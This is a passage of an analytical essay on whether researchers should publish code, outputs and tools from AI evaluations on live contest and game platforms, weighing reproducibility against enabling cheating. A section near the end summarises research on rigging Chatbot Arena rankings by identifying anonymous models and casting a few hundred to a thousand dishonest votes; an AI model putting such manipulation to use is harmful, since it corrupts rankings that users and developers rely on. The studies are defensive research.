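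Game-playing programs become less risky to release as other people publish equally strong ones. For example, releasing Equim-chan's original model would probably add little to cheating now that anyone can download trained versions of Mortal. A submission scaffold stays risky to release unless the site opens an official channel for researchers or changes its interface so that the old code stops working.

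An indefinite delay can easily become permanent, as it did with Equim-chan's model. Naming a date or a specific event for release makes it easier to hold a researcher to the promise. Even if the delay ends on time, a company may withdraw the tested model before then, and nobody would be able to run it again.

### Publishing the generated outputs

A team can publish a model's outputs even if it withholds the code that submitted them. For a benchmark like CodeElo, skeptics could then resubmit any program that surprisingly passed, and thousands of contest programs would take up only a few megabytes.

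Complete records also let people ask questions the original researchers didn't consider. In *CCL-Bench 1.0*, Ding, Oh and colleagues (2026) collect traces, which are detailed, timed records of the work computers do while running language models. They noticed that some training runs were slower even though the chips did more of their communicating and computing at the same time, which normally saves time. Without repeating any runs, they wrote new analysis tools, applied them to the stored traces, and found that the slower runs were sending much more data.

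Some companies don't want to share traces because these can reveal how their systems are set up. Ding and colleagues suggest letting them submit only the calculated scores, but acknowledge that such submissions "sacrifice the auditability guarantee that a trace provides." The loss would be the same for a contest rating, since a reader who has only the rating can't look for misread verdicts or see how a different rule for failed attempts would change it.

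Pass or fail records for every attempt let readers recalculate the rating, but they don't show how the model succeeded. If a model with internet access looked up a published solution, the judge would record an ordinary pass. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026), a guide to how tests get spoiled, notes that some of the evidence of contamination appears only in transcripts and tool-use logs.

A random sample of the outputs is a reasonable compromise when some of them are sensitive. If a fraction *f* of the recorded successes is false, the chance that a sample of *n* contains at least one false success is about

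1 − (1 − f)^n

A reader who checks a sample of 60 programs has about a 95 percent chance of finding a false success if 5 percent of the reported successes are false, but only about a 45 percent chance if 1 percent are. A small sample can therefore expose a badly wrong result but may miss rare errors.

The calculation doesn't work if the team picks the sample to make itself look good. *InvisibleBench* (2025), a safety test for AI that supports caregivers, withholds 30 percent of its red-team set, the scenarios meant to provoke bad behavior. Readers can use the other 70 percent to judge the withheld part only if the set was divided at random, and the same is true of a sample of outputs.

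### What a hash can prove

A team can prevent selective publication by posting a cryptographic hash of every output before anyone chooses the sample. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. The team can then use a public source of random numbers to pick the files it must reveal, and readers can check that each file matches its hash.

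Anthropic's public ledger had 7,349 hashes on November 2, each made from the details of one finding. At first, readers see little more than the hash and a date. Later they see whether Anthropic has sent the report, and when the disclosure period ends, they can see the details and check them against the hash.

A matching hash proves that the details haven't changed since the hash was published, but not that they are correct. A false finding can be hashed just as a true one can, and Anthropic marks some commitments as withdrawn. Likewise, the hash of a contest program doesn't show whether the judge accepted the program. The dates also need care, because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it calculated or published the hash.

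Hashes also don't hide short answers. If a survey question has seven possible answers, anyone can calculate all seven hashes and see which one matches. A researcher has to add a long random string to each answer before hashing it, and reveal that string later along with the answer.

### Giving the outputs to the platform alone

Another option is to give the outputs only to the platform they could be used to cheat on. This adds little for contest programs, because the site already has everything the scaffold submitted. It would be more useful for survey answers, typing records and poker hands, which a platform could use to test its detectors. Westwood could have offered a panel company the records of his system's complete runs without giving it the scripts.

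The platform can also check some claims better than anyone else, by comparing the researcher's records with its own. But a panel company would have a financial reason to play down evidence that AI can fool it. The check would inform readers only if the company published its findings, ideally with an outside reviewer.

A platform also needs staff to look at the material. Open-source maintainers have a strong reason to read reports of flaws in their software, yet they had responded to only 3,635 of the 5,087 reports that Anthropic sent them. A small mahjong site might never open thousands of game records sent by a stranger.

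## Can the evaluation be run without giving anyone a tool for cheating?

A team can run the models' programs on its own computers, against its own tests. It then submits nothing to a live contest site, so it has no submission scaffold to withhold and can publish all its code. Good tests are hard to write, however. A team can also ask the platform for permission to take part, which lets the contest organizers decide what an AI system may do there, though platforms don't give everyone permission.

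### Building a local judge

Contest sites rarely publish all their tests. Codeforces shows them after a contest but cuts off any longer than about 400 characters, according to *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), the paper on DeepMind's first system for programming contests. That hides most of the tests that catch slow programs, because they need long inputs, such as a list of 200,000 numbers.

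Researchers therefore have to write substitutes. For *CodeContests+*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had language models write three small programs for each problem. A generator produces the inputs, including very large ones and awkward special cases. A validator checks that each input obeys the problem's stated limits and reports violations so the model can correct the generator. A checker handles problems with several acceptable answers. A known correct solution supplies the answers for the validated inputs.

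The validator matters because an invalid test can fail a correct program. Suppose a problem asks for an order in which to take university courses, with prerequisites first. If the generator produces two courses that each require the other, no valid order exists, and a correct program may crash. Wang and colleagues mention that even the 2007 ICPC World Finals had a problem with an incorrect test.

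To find out how good a set of tests is, researchers run it on programs whose official verdicts they already know and calculate two rates:

true positive rate = correct programs accepted / all correct programs

true negative rate = wrong programs rejected / all wrong programs

A set of tests must both accept correct programs and reject wrong ones. A single easy test accepts every correct program but also most of the wrong ones, and a single broken test may reject every program.

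### How wrong programs get through

DeepMind released CodeContests, a large collection of contest problems, with AlphaCode in 2022. Its researchers made more tests by randomly changing the inputs of the ones they could see, for example by adding one to a number or swapping two letters. They kept a new input only if 30 correct programs all gave the same output for it.

The team then took 50 problems that one of their models had apparently solved and read one accepted program for each. With the original tests, 62 percent of the accepted programs were wrong. With the extra tests, and after the team had dropped problems with too few tests, 4 percent were wrong. But many others were too slow for the contest's limits despite using a correct method, which brought the share that were wrong or too slow to 46 percent. The extra tests missed the slow programs because small random changes to a short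 input rarely produce the huge inputs that expose them.

The 4 percent figure comes from two programs out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 14 percent. Wang and colleagues later ran their validators on the 1.18 million tests that DeepMind had generated and found that only 67.1 percent were valid. They also ran 1.72 million real submissions to 10,166 of the problems. On more than 4,000 of those problems, CodeContests rejected at least nine-tenths of the correct programs, so a model could have solved them all and still scored close to zero on them. The causes included invalid tests and a lack of checkers for problems with several right answers.

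*CodeHacker* has newer figures. Its researchers built an AI agent that studies a faulty program and looks for an input that breaks it, and they added the inputs it found to CodeContests+. These are the results for 1,000 problems that don't need a special checker:

| Test suite | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 23.7% | 1.0% |
| CodeContests+ | 14.3% | 4.0% |
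| CodeContests+ with the agent's tests | 3.7% | 4.1% |

CodeContests does better on correct programs here than in the earlier study because the researchers first removed its invalid tests. DeepMind's 4 percent is the share of *accepted* programs that were wrong, while the table's 23.7 percent is the share of *wrong* programs that the tests accepted, so the two figures don't conflict. The agent designed its tests to break particular programs, so they may do less well on new mistakes.

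Weak tests do more damage when a model gets several attempts. Suppose a suite accepts 4 percent of wrong programs, and a model that can't solve a problem submits eight programs. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.96⁸, or about 28 percent. If the suite accepts 24 percent, the chance is about 89 percent. Real errors aren't independent, since a model often repeats the same mistake, so the actual effect is smaller.

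On the problems in *CodeHacker*, stronger tests lowered five models' first-attempt scores by only 1.7 to 3.5 percentage points. DeepSeek V3.2, for example, fell from 83.3 to 81.6 percent. Gemini 3.0 Flash and GPT-5 Mini swapped places, but they were only 0.2 points apart both before and after, too little to tell which is better. Weak tests may therefore be enough to show that one model is far ahead of another, but not to rank close competitors.

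### Better tests from contests that have ended

ICPC-Eval uses problems from 11 recent ICPC contests. *CP-Agent* (2026), a later paper that uses the benchmark, reports that the benchmark's developers started with 139 problems and kept 118. They left out problems with essential pictures, problems without an official solution, and interactive problems, in which a program exchanges messages with the judge as it runs. They also wrote 12 special checkers.

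AetherCode, which criticizes CodeElo for using the live Codeforces judge, took much more work. It has 456 problems from major student contests. A few of the contests publish their official tests. For the rest, Wang and colleagues used the generator and validator method from CodeContests+ and had people check the validators. They then recruited 67 experienced contestants to write extra tests against wrong solutions that had passed the existing ones.

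The finished tests gave the right verdict on all of the more than 30,000 human solutions the team had collected. This result is less convincing because the experts had kept writing tests until the wrong solutions in that same collection failed. The team also only guaranteed at least 20 wrong solutions per problem. Even if those 20 had been a new random sample and the tests had rejected them all, the tests could still accept up to 14 percent of wrong solutions. Models may also make mistakes that human contestants don't. The team seems to have recognized part of the problem, since it had reviewers, each with at least three ICPC gold medals, inspect the tests for every problem.

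*Idea First, Code Later* avoided writing tests by using contests whose complete official tests were available. Its 83 problems come from regional ICPC contests and from examinations in a programming course at the National University of Singapore. The paper tested 19 models on each problem in three ways: with no help, with a solution plan the model had written itself, and with a plan written by an expert. That produced 4,731 programs, none of which had to be submitted to a public judge.

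The design also let the researchers test whether a model could think of a method separately from whether it could write the code. GPT-5 solved 67.5 percent of the problems without help and 83.1 percent with the expert plan, so even a correct plan didn't always lead to a working program. Because the contests had public scoreboards, they could work out where each model would have placed among the human teams.

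The team released the problems with their full tests and expert plans, and the course instructor gave permission to redistribute the examination problems and plans. The contests finished years ago, so nobody can use the release to gain rank in them. The researchers advised teachers not to reuse the problems in exams, since a student could copy the plan, but replacing a few old exam questions is a small burden.

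### Checking a local judge against the real one

OpenAI used a local judge to rate its models on Codeforces problems. For *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), it simulated 12 contests from December 2023 to August 2024, using the full set of tests for each problem. Its o3 model reached a rating of 2724, which would have put it among the site's top 200 active contestants. In the same paper, the ordinary o1 model reached 1673. The rating of 1807 that The Decoder reported for o1 was for a version with extra training for contests.

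To test its own judge, OpenAI manually submitted solutions for the hardest problems to Codeforces. OpenAI reports that the two judges matched closely, but doesn't give the number of submissions or disagreements. Other researchers could repeat this check with little effort. If a team submits 100 randomly chosen programs by hand and Codeforces agrees with the team's own judge on every one, the true rate of disagreement is probably below 3 percent.

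Most teams would have more trouble getting the tests. OpenAI's notes on data and grading don't explain how it obtained complete tests for Codeforces problems, so an outsider can't repeat the simulation in the same way. The paper includes a table showing how many of o3's 1,162 attempts at each problem passed. A skeptic can see, for example, that only 9 attempts passed on one problem counted as solved, and 1,161 on another.

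### What a local judge can't copy

A simulated contest lacks some features of a real one. OpenAI dropped a contest because it had an interactive problem that was inconvenient to grade. It let the model make ten attempts against the full tests, while human contestants see only the results of preliminary tests during a round. It also had to decide how much credit to give for speed, because a model can work on every problem at once. It gave o3 the median score of the people who had solved the same problem with the same number of failed attempts.

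Time limits are also hard to copy. *CodeHacker* used the same Windows compiler setup as Codeforces, but that doesn't reproduce the speed of the site's machines.

Public tests also go out of date because developers may train new models on them. A live site keeps producing new problems, but a team that judges offline has to keep rebuilding its tests or accept that its scores will gradually become less informative.

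In return, readers can inspect everything. Anyone who doubts a verdict can run the program and look at the test that decided it.

Judging offline removes the need for code that submits to a live site, but a cheater may still want the system being tested. The *CodeHacker* agent never touches a live site, but it finds inputs that break other people's programs, which Codeforces contestants can earn points for doing. Its code is public. One advantage of involving contest organizers is that they can respond to a tool like this more easily if they learn about it early.

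### ALE-Bench

*ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) turned 40 of AtCoder's heuristic contests, where the best score wins, into a benchmark. In one of these contests, contestants had to choose 50 of 1,000 food deliveries and plan the shortest route for them. The researchers came from the Japanese company Sakana AI, the University of Tokyo and AtCoder itself.

For each problem, AtCoder supplied the scoring program, a tool for viewing solutions, and the final human standings. Anyone can download the package, run an AI system on it, and see where the system would have placed. They don't need an account or a bot, or have to wonder whether they are breaking the site's terms. The team also published scripts for renting cloud computers similar to AtCoder's.

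AtCoder also improved the research by checking whether the models had copied anyone, which outsiders would have had trouble judging. An organizer who knew the leading human solutions read all 12 AI programs that had scored above a certain level in one experiment and found no sign of copying.

The package leaves out the live scoreboard, which AtCoder considers confidential. Human contestants can watch others' scores during a contest and sometimes guess from them which approaches work, so the AI systems had a slight disadvantage. The researchers also couldn't copy AtCoder's judge exactly, because its internal details aren't public.

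Imajuku and colleagues acknowledged that their work might change how contestants behave. They said they had discussed this thoroughly with the organizers, and warned that AI developers who secretly enter contests are breaking the rules.

### How AtCoder's rules changed

The benchmark came with an AI agent, ALE-Agent, that writes many candidate programs, scores them, and keeps improving the best ones. It wrote about 1,000 programs for a typical problem. On a set of ten problems, its average result would have put it in the top 7 percent of contestants. It did much better in contests of about four hours than in contests of a week or more, since few people can try more than a handful of approaches in four hours.

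AtCoder restricted the automatic generation and selection of many programs in June 2025, the same month the ALE-Bench paper appeared. AtCoder's *Introduction of Generative AI Rules in AHC* (2025) says "recent research" had shown how powerful this technique was in short contests. It calls the new rule a preventive measure and says most contestants' past use of AI would still be allowed. The full rules (AtCoder, 2025) add that the technique could make contests "pay-to-win", because people with more money could run more attempts.

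AtCoder doesn't name the research, but it is probably ALE-Bench, which fits the description and which three AtCoder employees worked on. If so, the organizers knew about the technique before contestants could read the paper, and had time to write a rule. If a researcher published without telling the site, the organizers would have to find out about the technique from the standings.

The rule worked for about a year. Then ordinary AI services began to repeatedly test and improve code on their own. AtCoder's *Planned Changes to the Generative AI Rules for AHC* (2026) reported that some did so even when given only a standard prompt. Users couldn't easily tell what a service was doing internally, so an honest contestant could break the rule without knowing.

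AtCoder first planned to allow such services in long contests and ban generative AI in short ones. The ban in short contests took effect on August 29, 2026, with exceptions for translation and certain code completion tools. AtCoder said it allowed the completion tools because they respond immediately, without first reasoning about the problem, and because heuristic contests require too much typing to do without them.

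At the end of July, AtCoder changed its mind about long contests and proposed two divisions, one for humans only and one that allows AI. According to its user survey, *長期AHCの参加部門に関するアンケート* (2026), everyone would solve the same problem and appear in the same standings, marked by division, but each division would have separate ratings. In August, AtCoder said it would announce the starting date later.

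Separate ratings would protect people who don't use AI from losing rank to people who do. They would also reduce the harm from publishing an AI tool, though a cheater could still enter the human-only division and use AI secretly.

The AI division wouldn't give researchers a place to test their own systems, because AtCoder wants it to remain a contest between people who use generally available AI services. The draft rules would ban dedicated tools that automate the whole process, and they name ALE-Agent as an example. AtCoder is also considering allowing only an official AI service, with a fixed allowance for each contestant. That would make contests fairer to people with less money, but it would exclude all outside systems.

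### Official accounts for AI

A researcher who wants to enter a custom system in a live contest therefore needs special permission. Sakana AI has this permission, and its ALE-Agent competes on AtCoder under the account name fishylene. In December 2025 the agent won a four-hour contest against 804 people, in a run that cost about $1,300. Sakana AI calculated that the agent's results up to then would give it a rating of 2592, or 66th place among active users.

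Sakana AI's agent competed under a named account, which settles several questions that CodeElo left open. AtCoder ran the contest and judged the programs, and anyone can look up the account's results, including the contests in which it did badly. Sakana AI also published logs of how the agent reached its winning solution. Readers don't need the code that submitted the agent's programs to confirm that it won. They still have to take Sakana AI's word that no person helped the agent during the contest.

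OpenAI has had similar arrangements. In 2024, the committee of the International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students, let it enter a model, and a member of the technical committee provided a website for submitting solutions. Limited to 50 submissions per problem, like the students, the model scored 213 points, close to the middle of the field. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it would have scored 362, just enough for a gold medal, so a researcher who ignored the contest's limit could have made the model look far better than it was.

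AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) announces an exhibition match between the human finalists and an OpenAI agent, with an extra 600,000 yen for a person who beats the AI and finishes first. AtCoder arranged the same kind of match for its 2026 algorithm finals. Everyone knows which competitor is the AI, so nobody mistakes its result for a person's.

In an older example, the mahjong site Tenhou let Microsoft's program Suphx play under its own name. Suphx played more than 5,000 games against people, but Tenhou kept it out of the top room, which was for humans only. Suphx could therefore earn a rank that other players recognized without entering the games that mattered most to the strongest of them.

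Tenhou reportedly refused an account to Equim-chan, the independent developer of Mortal, so Equim-chan couldn't measure Mortal against people in ranked play. Entering it secretly would have broken the rules, and Equim-chan was worried about helping others break them.

### Who gets left out

A platform has understandable reasons to prefer a large company. The company has a reputation to lose, can assign someone to answer questions, and may bring publicity or sponsorship. A small site can't supervise dozens of experimental bots, and its users didn't sign up to play against them.

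But if only large organizations get permission, only they can produce results that a platform has confirmed. Independent developers, students and small university groups have to rely on simulations, which readers may take less seriously. Restricting permission also makes results harder to check. If a company reports that its program is better than nearly all human players, the people most interested in testing that claim may be rivals or critics whom the platform has no reason to admit.

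Platforms could reduce this problem without opening their ranked games to everyone. They could publish the conditions for an AI account and apply the same conditions to individuals. They could also offer unrated rooms where people volunteer to play against AI, or set aside a few days a year for testing. ALE-Bench is probably the most practical model for contest sites, because AtCoder had to do most of the work only once and any number of people can use the result. This approach would work less well for poker or mahjong, where a record of old games doesn't show how people would have responded to a new opponent.

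### Warning the platform first

Sometimes the research is about a weakness in the platform, and its operators need to know about it whether or not they want to cooperate. Chatbot Arena shows users two anonymous answers to the same question and asks which is better. In 2025, two groups of researchers published ways to distort the resulting rankings.

The group that warned the site in August 2024 found that an attacker could tell which model had written an answer more than 95 percent of the time, which defeats the anonymity. About a thousand dishonest votes could then noticeably change a model's position. The researchers showed this in an offline copy of the voting system, so they didn't have to corrupt the real rankings.

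Chatbot Arena's existing protections included a bot-blocking service, limits on how often people could vote, and a way of detecting malicious users. The site was adding logins and reCAPTCHA by the time the paper came out. The researchers concluded that the defenses made an attack substantially more expensive, but not impossible. Requiring logins also deters some honest voters who don't want to create an account.

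In the other study, *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025), Min, Pang and colleagues tested their attacks on about 1.7 million old votes. They found that a few hundred new votes could raise a model's rank, even if most of them were about other models. They also tested several defenses and published their code. Because their experiments used old votes, other researchers could check the results without casting false votes on the site.

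The warning gave the site several months to prepare before the first paper appeared. Almost any researcher can warn a platform, including someone who would never get an official account. A warning works best when the platform can do something about the problem, as Chatbot Arena could by adding a login page.

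## How can the value of checking be weighed against the risk of cheating?

Some teams still have to decide what to publish because their test needs the live platform, its operators won't give them an official account, and warning the operators doesn't make the code less useful to a cheater.

A proper case for withholding an artifact needs five premises:

1. The artifact works on the real platform.
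2. People would cheat with it who otherwise would not.
3. The platform can't cheaply stop them.
4. The harm they do exceeds the loss to people who want to check the result.
5. No milder restriction would do as well.

If a team is 80 percent sure of each of the five premises and the premises are independent, it should be only about 33 percent sure that all five are true. In practice the premises tend to be true or false together, so the real figure is probably higher. When the possible harm is enormous, as with a pathogen, secrecy can make sense even if the premises are probably not all true. Cheating for rank does much less harm, so withholding should at least require that all five are more likely true than not.

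### Testing the premises

Research code often fails outside the laboratory. For example, a script that logs in to a website stops working when the site is redesigned. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, call this a question of sufficiency, meaning whether a publication contains everything a wrongdoer needs or is useless without a lot of extra money and skill.

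But if researchers ran their test on a live platform, they have usually shown that the code works there. Even if it needs a repair, one person can make and share the fix, as happened with Nexto's offline restriction. The first premise is more useful for shortening the list of things worth withholding, because a scoring program or a table of verdicts is of no use on a contest site.

The second premise fails if the people who want to cheat already have a tool. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging this by the most capable wrongdoers, who need the least help. They expect a publication to be most helpful to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who can use the knowledge but couldn't have produced it. For Pluribus, a professional poker bot operation was probably above that zone, and a player who couldn't program was below it as long as only pseudocode was public.

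Each part of a release helps different people. Code mostly helps less skilled people, since experts can rebuild it from the paper, and trained weights help people who can't afford the training. A submission scaffold helps only a small group of people who can run a script but can't write one or get an AI model to write it, and who don't want to paste their answers in by hand.

A platform can defend itself more easily than most victims of misuse because a single operator controls it. Codeforces could read a published scaffold and change its submission page so that the scaffold stops working. Shevlane and Dafoe count this kind of central fix in favor of publication, because nobody has to persuade thousands of people to protect themselves.

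However, breaking the script doesn't stop contestants from pasting in a model's answers by hand. To catch them, the site has to recognize AI-written programs, which is much harder. One organizer told Pan and colleagues about users who had relied on AI across thirty contests without the automatic checker ever flagging them. This supports the third premise but weakens the second. If pasting by hand works about as well and is just as hard to catch, the script won't add many cheaters.

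People who doubt the fourth premise can point out that a contest rating is only a number in a game and moderators can correct it, while a false claim about an AI system may mislead everyone who relies on it. But the contestants never agreed to be harmed for somebody's research, and cheating can spoil a round even for people who keep their places.

Um_nik gives an example from Codeforces Global Round 29. Problem G, worth 4,500 points, got more correct solutions than problem F, worth 3,000, because cheaters could solve it with a language model. Honest contestants saw the solve counts, assumed G was easy, and skipped F and sometimes E to work on it. Removing the cheaters afterward couldn't undo the effect on those contestants.

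As for the fifth premise, a milder restriction than withholding everything is nearly always available, such as publishing only the outputs or letting one reviewer rerun the test. Defenders of secrecy can reply that milder restrictions take work and sometimes fail. A hobbyist can't vet applicants for years, and an approved applicant can leak the files. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, cite Meta's release of its LLaMA 1 model in March 2023 as evidence that limits on who can use a model are hard to enforce.

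That may be a good reason to withhold a scaffold or a trained model completely, but it isn't a reason to withhold the verdicts.

### Attackers and defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe, then at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, wrote their paper after a dispute over GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI initially withheld the trained weights of the larger versions because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews and fake news. Critics of this decision borrowed arguments from computer security, where researchers commonly warn a software maker about a flaw and later publish it.

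Shevlane and Dafoe argue that this practice works for software because a programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and users may receive it automatically. Flaws in door locks can be harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system in each building.

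The authors therefore compare how much a publication would help attackers and defenders. They ask whether each group would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether it can apply it. For defenders, they also ask how many people would work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how much it would cost to spread. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

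They mention poker and online gambling as activities where an AI system can take a person's place. These activities are vulnerable because players ordinarily assume their opponents are human. No software update can reliably show who is choosing the moves, even if a site operator can release one overnight.

The framework fits ranked platforms badly because it deliberately leaves out every benefit of publication except better security. One omitted benefit is finding out whether a model really earned its rating, which is the main reason to release an evaluation artifact. A team that used only this framework would almost always withhold its scaffold, since the code helps cheaters at least a little and hardly helps the platform.

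The framework also deals with knowledge, and a scaffold contains almost none. Any web programmer already knows how to fill in a form automatically, so the code only saves them work. To estimate how many people would cheat if that work were done for them, a team has to judge how lazy or busy potential cheaters are, which is harder than judging their skill.

### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues ask how much a release would add to existing risks. They designed their six steps for foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) whose weights anyone can download. The steps also work for smaller things, such as a Codeforces submission scaffold in late 2026:

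| Step | Question | Answer for the scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Threat identification | Who would misuse it, and how? | A contestant in a rated round, or one person running many accounts |
| Existing risk | How much misuse happens already? | Contestants paste in answers from chatbots, but nobody has a good count |
| Existing defenses | What limits it now? | Comparison of programs, user reports, moderators' reviews and removals |
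| Evidence of marginal risk | What would the release add? | A few minutes saved per round on one account, and more on hundreds |
| Ease of defense | Could anyone stop the extra misuse? | The site could limit submissions or change its pages |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | What could make these answers wrong? | Undetected cheating, and AI agents that can already use the site without a scaffold |

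The fourth row shows why "it could help cheaters" is too vague, since the same code adds almost nothing for one user and possibly a lot for another. Kapoor and colleagues found similar gaps in research on far more serious dangers. They judged the risk analysis incomplete in six of seven studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons. They concluded that those six hadn't shown that open models increased the risk, but didn't claim that the studies were wrong.

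This kind of evidence is especially hard to get for ranked platforms, because most of the relevant records belong to the platform and the cheaters who matter most are the ones it didn't catch. The evidence also goes out of date quickly, because each stronger model changes what a cheater can do both with and without the scaffold.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework isn't enough for deciding whether to release something. It has no way to weigh benefits against risks, and it doesn't count what is lost by keeping something private. For evaluation code and outputs, it therefore leaves out all the benefits of letting others check the evaluation.

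### What if somebody else has already published?

The two frameworks give different answers when similar tools are already public. Kapoor and colleagues count those tools as part of the existing risk, so another one may add very little to it. Shevlane and Dafoe consider whether wrongdoers could discover something themselves, but they reject the excuse that others have published similar work or soon will. They want each researcher to ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

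Suppose ten teams have each built an equally strong mahjong program. The first release would add 50 cheaters, and the other nine would add none. If all ten teams publish, each can truthfully say that its own release made no difference, because there would have been 50 cheaters without it. But there would have been 50 fewer cheaters if all ten had withheld their programs.

Shevlane and Dafoe's question shows the problem with this excuse, at least where a few developers control the supply. Mahjong programmers, for example, might have delayed cheating for a while if they had made an agreement in 2022. Programming contestants would still have chatbots whatever evaluation researchers agreed to, so for their contests it makes more sense to start from the tools people already have, as Kapoor and colleagues do.

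### An example with invented numbers

Neither framework shows how to compare harm to players with work for researchers. An example with invented numbers can make the comparison clearer.

A team has built a tool that plays ranked matches on a game site. If the team withholds it, cheaters will need two months to rebuild it. If the team publishes it, 50 more people will cheat each month during that time, and each will spoil 20 matches a month. Withholding therefore spares

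50 × 20 × 2 = 2,000 matches.

Thirty research groups want to check the team's result. Without the tool, each group has to spend 40 hours building its own, for a total of

30 × 40 = 1,200 hours.

Withholding takes 36 minutes of the researchers' time for every match it spares. If general-purpose models already do what most cheaters want, so that publication would add only 5 cheaters a month, withholding would spare only 200 matches but still take 1,200 hours, or six hours per match. Many people might accept 36 minutes per match, but six hours is much harder to defend.

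Weighing matches spared from cheating against research time takes judgment, even when both are measured in hours. If each match lasts 20 minutes and has one honest player, 2,000 matches take up about 667 hours of honest players' time. But a cheated player may also lose rank or confidence in the site, and may have enjoyed the match anyway. An hour of a researcher's work may produce a correction that helps thousands of people, or nothing at all. The players harmed may also get no benefit from the research.

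The total of 1,200 hours can also be misleading. If 20 of the 30 groups give up because rebuilding is too much trouble, the total falls to 400 hours, but only because 20 checks never happen. A team should count abandoned checks separately, especially if its result is surprising or many people rely on it.

The two-month delay is just as uncertain. If a research group can rebuild the tool in 40 hours, one group could finish in a week and publish its version, and withholding would then spare about 230 matches instead of 2,000. Something like this happened with GPT-2. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University, published a replication in 2019 to show that a malicious group could easily make one too. But if cheaters rebuild the tool and sell it privately at a high price, withholding may keep it from ordinary players for much longer than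 two months.

### What contestants can get from general models

In programming contests, the second premise is now very weak. At AtCoder's world finals in July 2026, an OpenAI system played an exhibition match against the human finalists. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that it solved all five algorithm problems and scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300. According to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), the problems included two that none of the 12 human finalists could solve.

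OpenAI ran that system itself, so it may have used far more computing power than a cheater could afford. But Borys Minaiev, who works on OpenAI's reasoning models, said it combined a model comparable to GPT-5.6, which was about to go on sale, with a small program that let the model do more computing on each problem. The system had no internet access.

The November test in NetEase, which compared AI models with a contest champion, was closer to what a contestant could do at home. The technology outlet Xinzhiyuan pasted in a problem that only one of 519 contestants had solved in a Codeforces Division 1 round five days earlier. The models got a single prompt, with no internet access and no follow-up questions. GPT-6.2 Astra returned a program in about 12.5 minutes, and Gemini 4 Neon took about 15.5. Claude Opus 5.5, which had no tools in that run, gave no solution and returned only a request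 to test its idea with a small program.

The testers checked the two programs on their own computers with 10,000 small cases and found no errors. They also compared the programs on six larger cases. They didn't submit anything to Codeforces, whose hidden tests might have found a mistake. The humans had seven problems to solve in two hours, while each model had one. Still, on an easier problem from the same round, all three models produced matching programs in less than ten minutes each.

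The contest organizer AtCoder banned generative AI from its short heuristic contests, explaining that models could now find ideas, write code and improve it "simply from being given the problem statement."

As with CodeElo, a scaffold would save a single cheater little more than copying and pasting. A team that withholds a scaffold because of people with hundreds of accounts should say so, rather than suggest that withholding it protects contestants from ordinary AI cheating.

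Releasing some artifacts could still lead more people to cheat. If a team published an agent that got top results from a cheap model, it would help people cheat who can't afford the expensive AI plans that worry AtCoder. Before release, the team could check how much the agent helps by comparing it with the same model in an ordinary chat window. If the agent does only slightly better, there isn't much reason to withhold it.

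### How many people cheat with AI on Codeforces?

Pan and colleagues provide the best available count, based on about 4.8 million contest entries from 2022 to 2025. They found that Codeforces removed about 1.8 percent of participants in Division 2, which falls between the easiest and hardest divisions, for all kinds of cheating.

The removal rates didn't jump after Codeforces restricted AI in September 2024, and even fell slightly in Divisions 2 and 3. Moderators may have missed much of the new cheating, because AI can write a different program for each user. That seems more likely than the rule discouraging enough people to offset the temptation of better models. Nobody knows what share of cheaters the site catches, but if it caught one in five, a removal rate of 1.8 percent would mean that 9 percent had cheated.

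Pan and colleagues also looked for indirect signs of cheating. After the rule, more of the accepted programs were in Python, and more contestants submitted correct solutions at very regular intervals. The researchers say these patterns don't prove that any individual cheated. The regular timing is especially hard to interpret because the researchers included contestants with as few as three accepted programs.

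Three submissions have only two gaps between them, and these can easily be similar by chance. If the middle submission came at a random moment between the other two, the gaps would meet the looser of the study's two standards for regularity about 14 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the exact formula. Among millions of entries, that could produce many false alarms. Chance alone wouldn't explain an increase in flagged entries, but their number would also rise if more contestants solved at least three problems.

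Even a confirmed case may not involve AI. Pan and colleagues interviewed a contestant who had appeared on a volunteer-run list of AI cheaters. The contestant denied using AI, said the ideas had come from classmates in a school computer lab, and opened a new account instead of appealing.

Counts from individual users are weaker still. ink65536 used the 124 removals after Good Bye 2025 to calculate that about 4.1 percent of the top contestants had used AI. Those 124 people came from the 3,140 places above ink65536, so the removal rate was actually about 3.9 percent. The count also covers only one round, and people are more likely to write about a round with many removals than about a normal one.

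The Codeforces user chenhongrui reported that 7 of the top 10 contestants in a Division 2 round had been identified as AI cheaters. That could be true even if few people cheat overall. In a round with 15,000 participants, if 1.8 percent cheat, that is 270 people, more than enough to fill the top ten if they use a strong model. A low average cheating rate for the whole round therefore doesn't rule out serious damage near the top.

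By spring 2026, strong contestants were complaining about this too. DNR, another Codeforces user, wrote that AI had solved seven problems in a Division 1 round, enough to put a fast cheater in the top four. A commenter guessed that cheaters made up more than a fifth of the top 100 in such rounds even after removals, judging by accounts whose results suddenly went from mediocre to excellent. The commenter didn't give a count, and some people do improve quickly.

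*Skill or Shortcut* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) offers indirect evidence from six years of data on a platform for cybersecurity contests. From 2023, participants solved challenges faster and their scores bunched together in a way that earlier variation couldn't explain. This suggests that AI has changed how people compete, but it doesn't show how many broke a rule.

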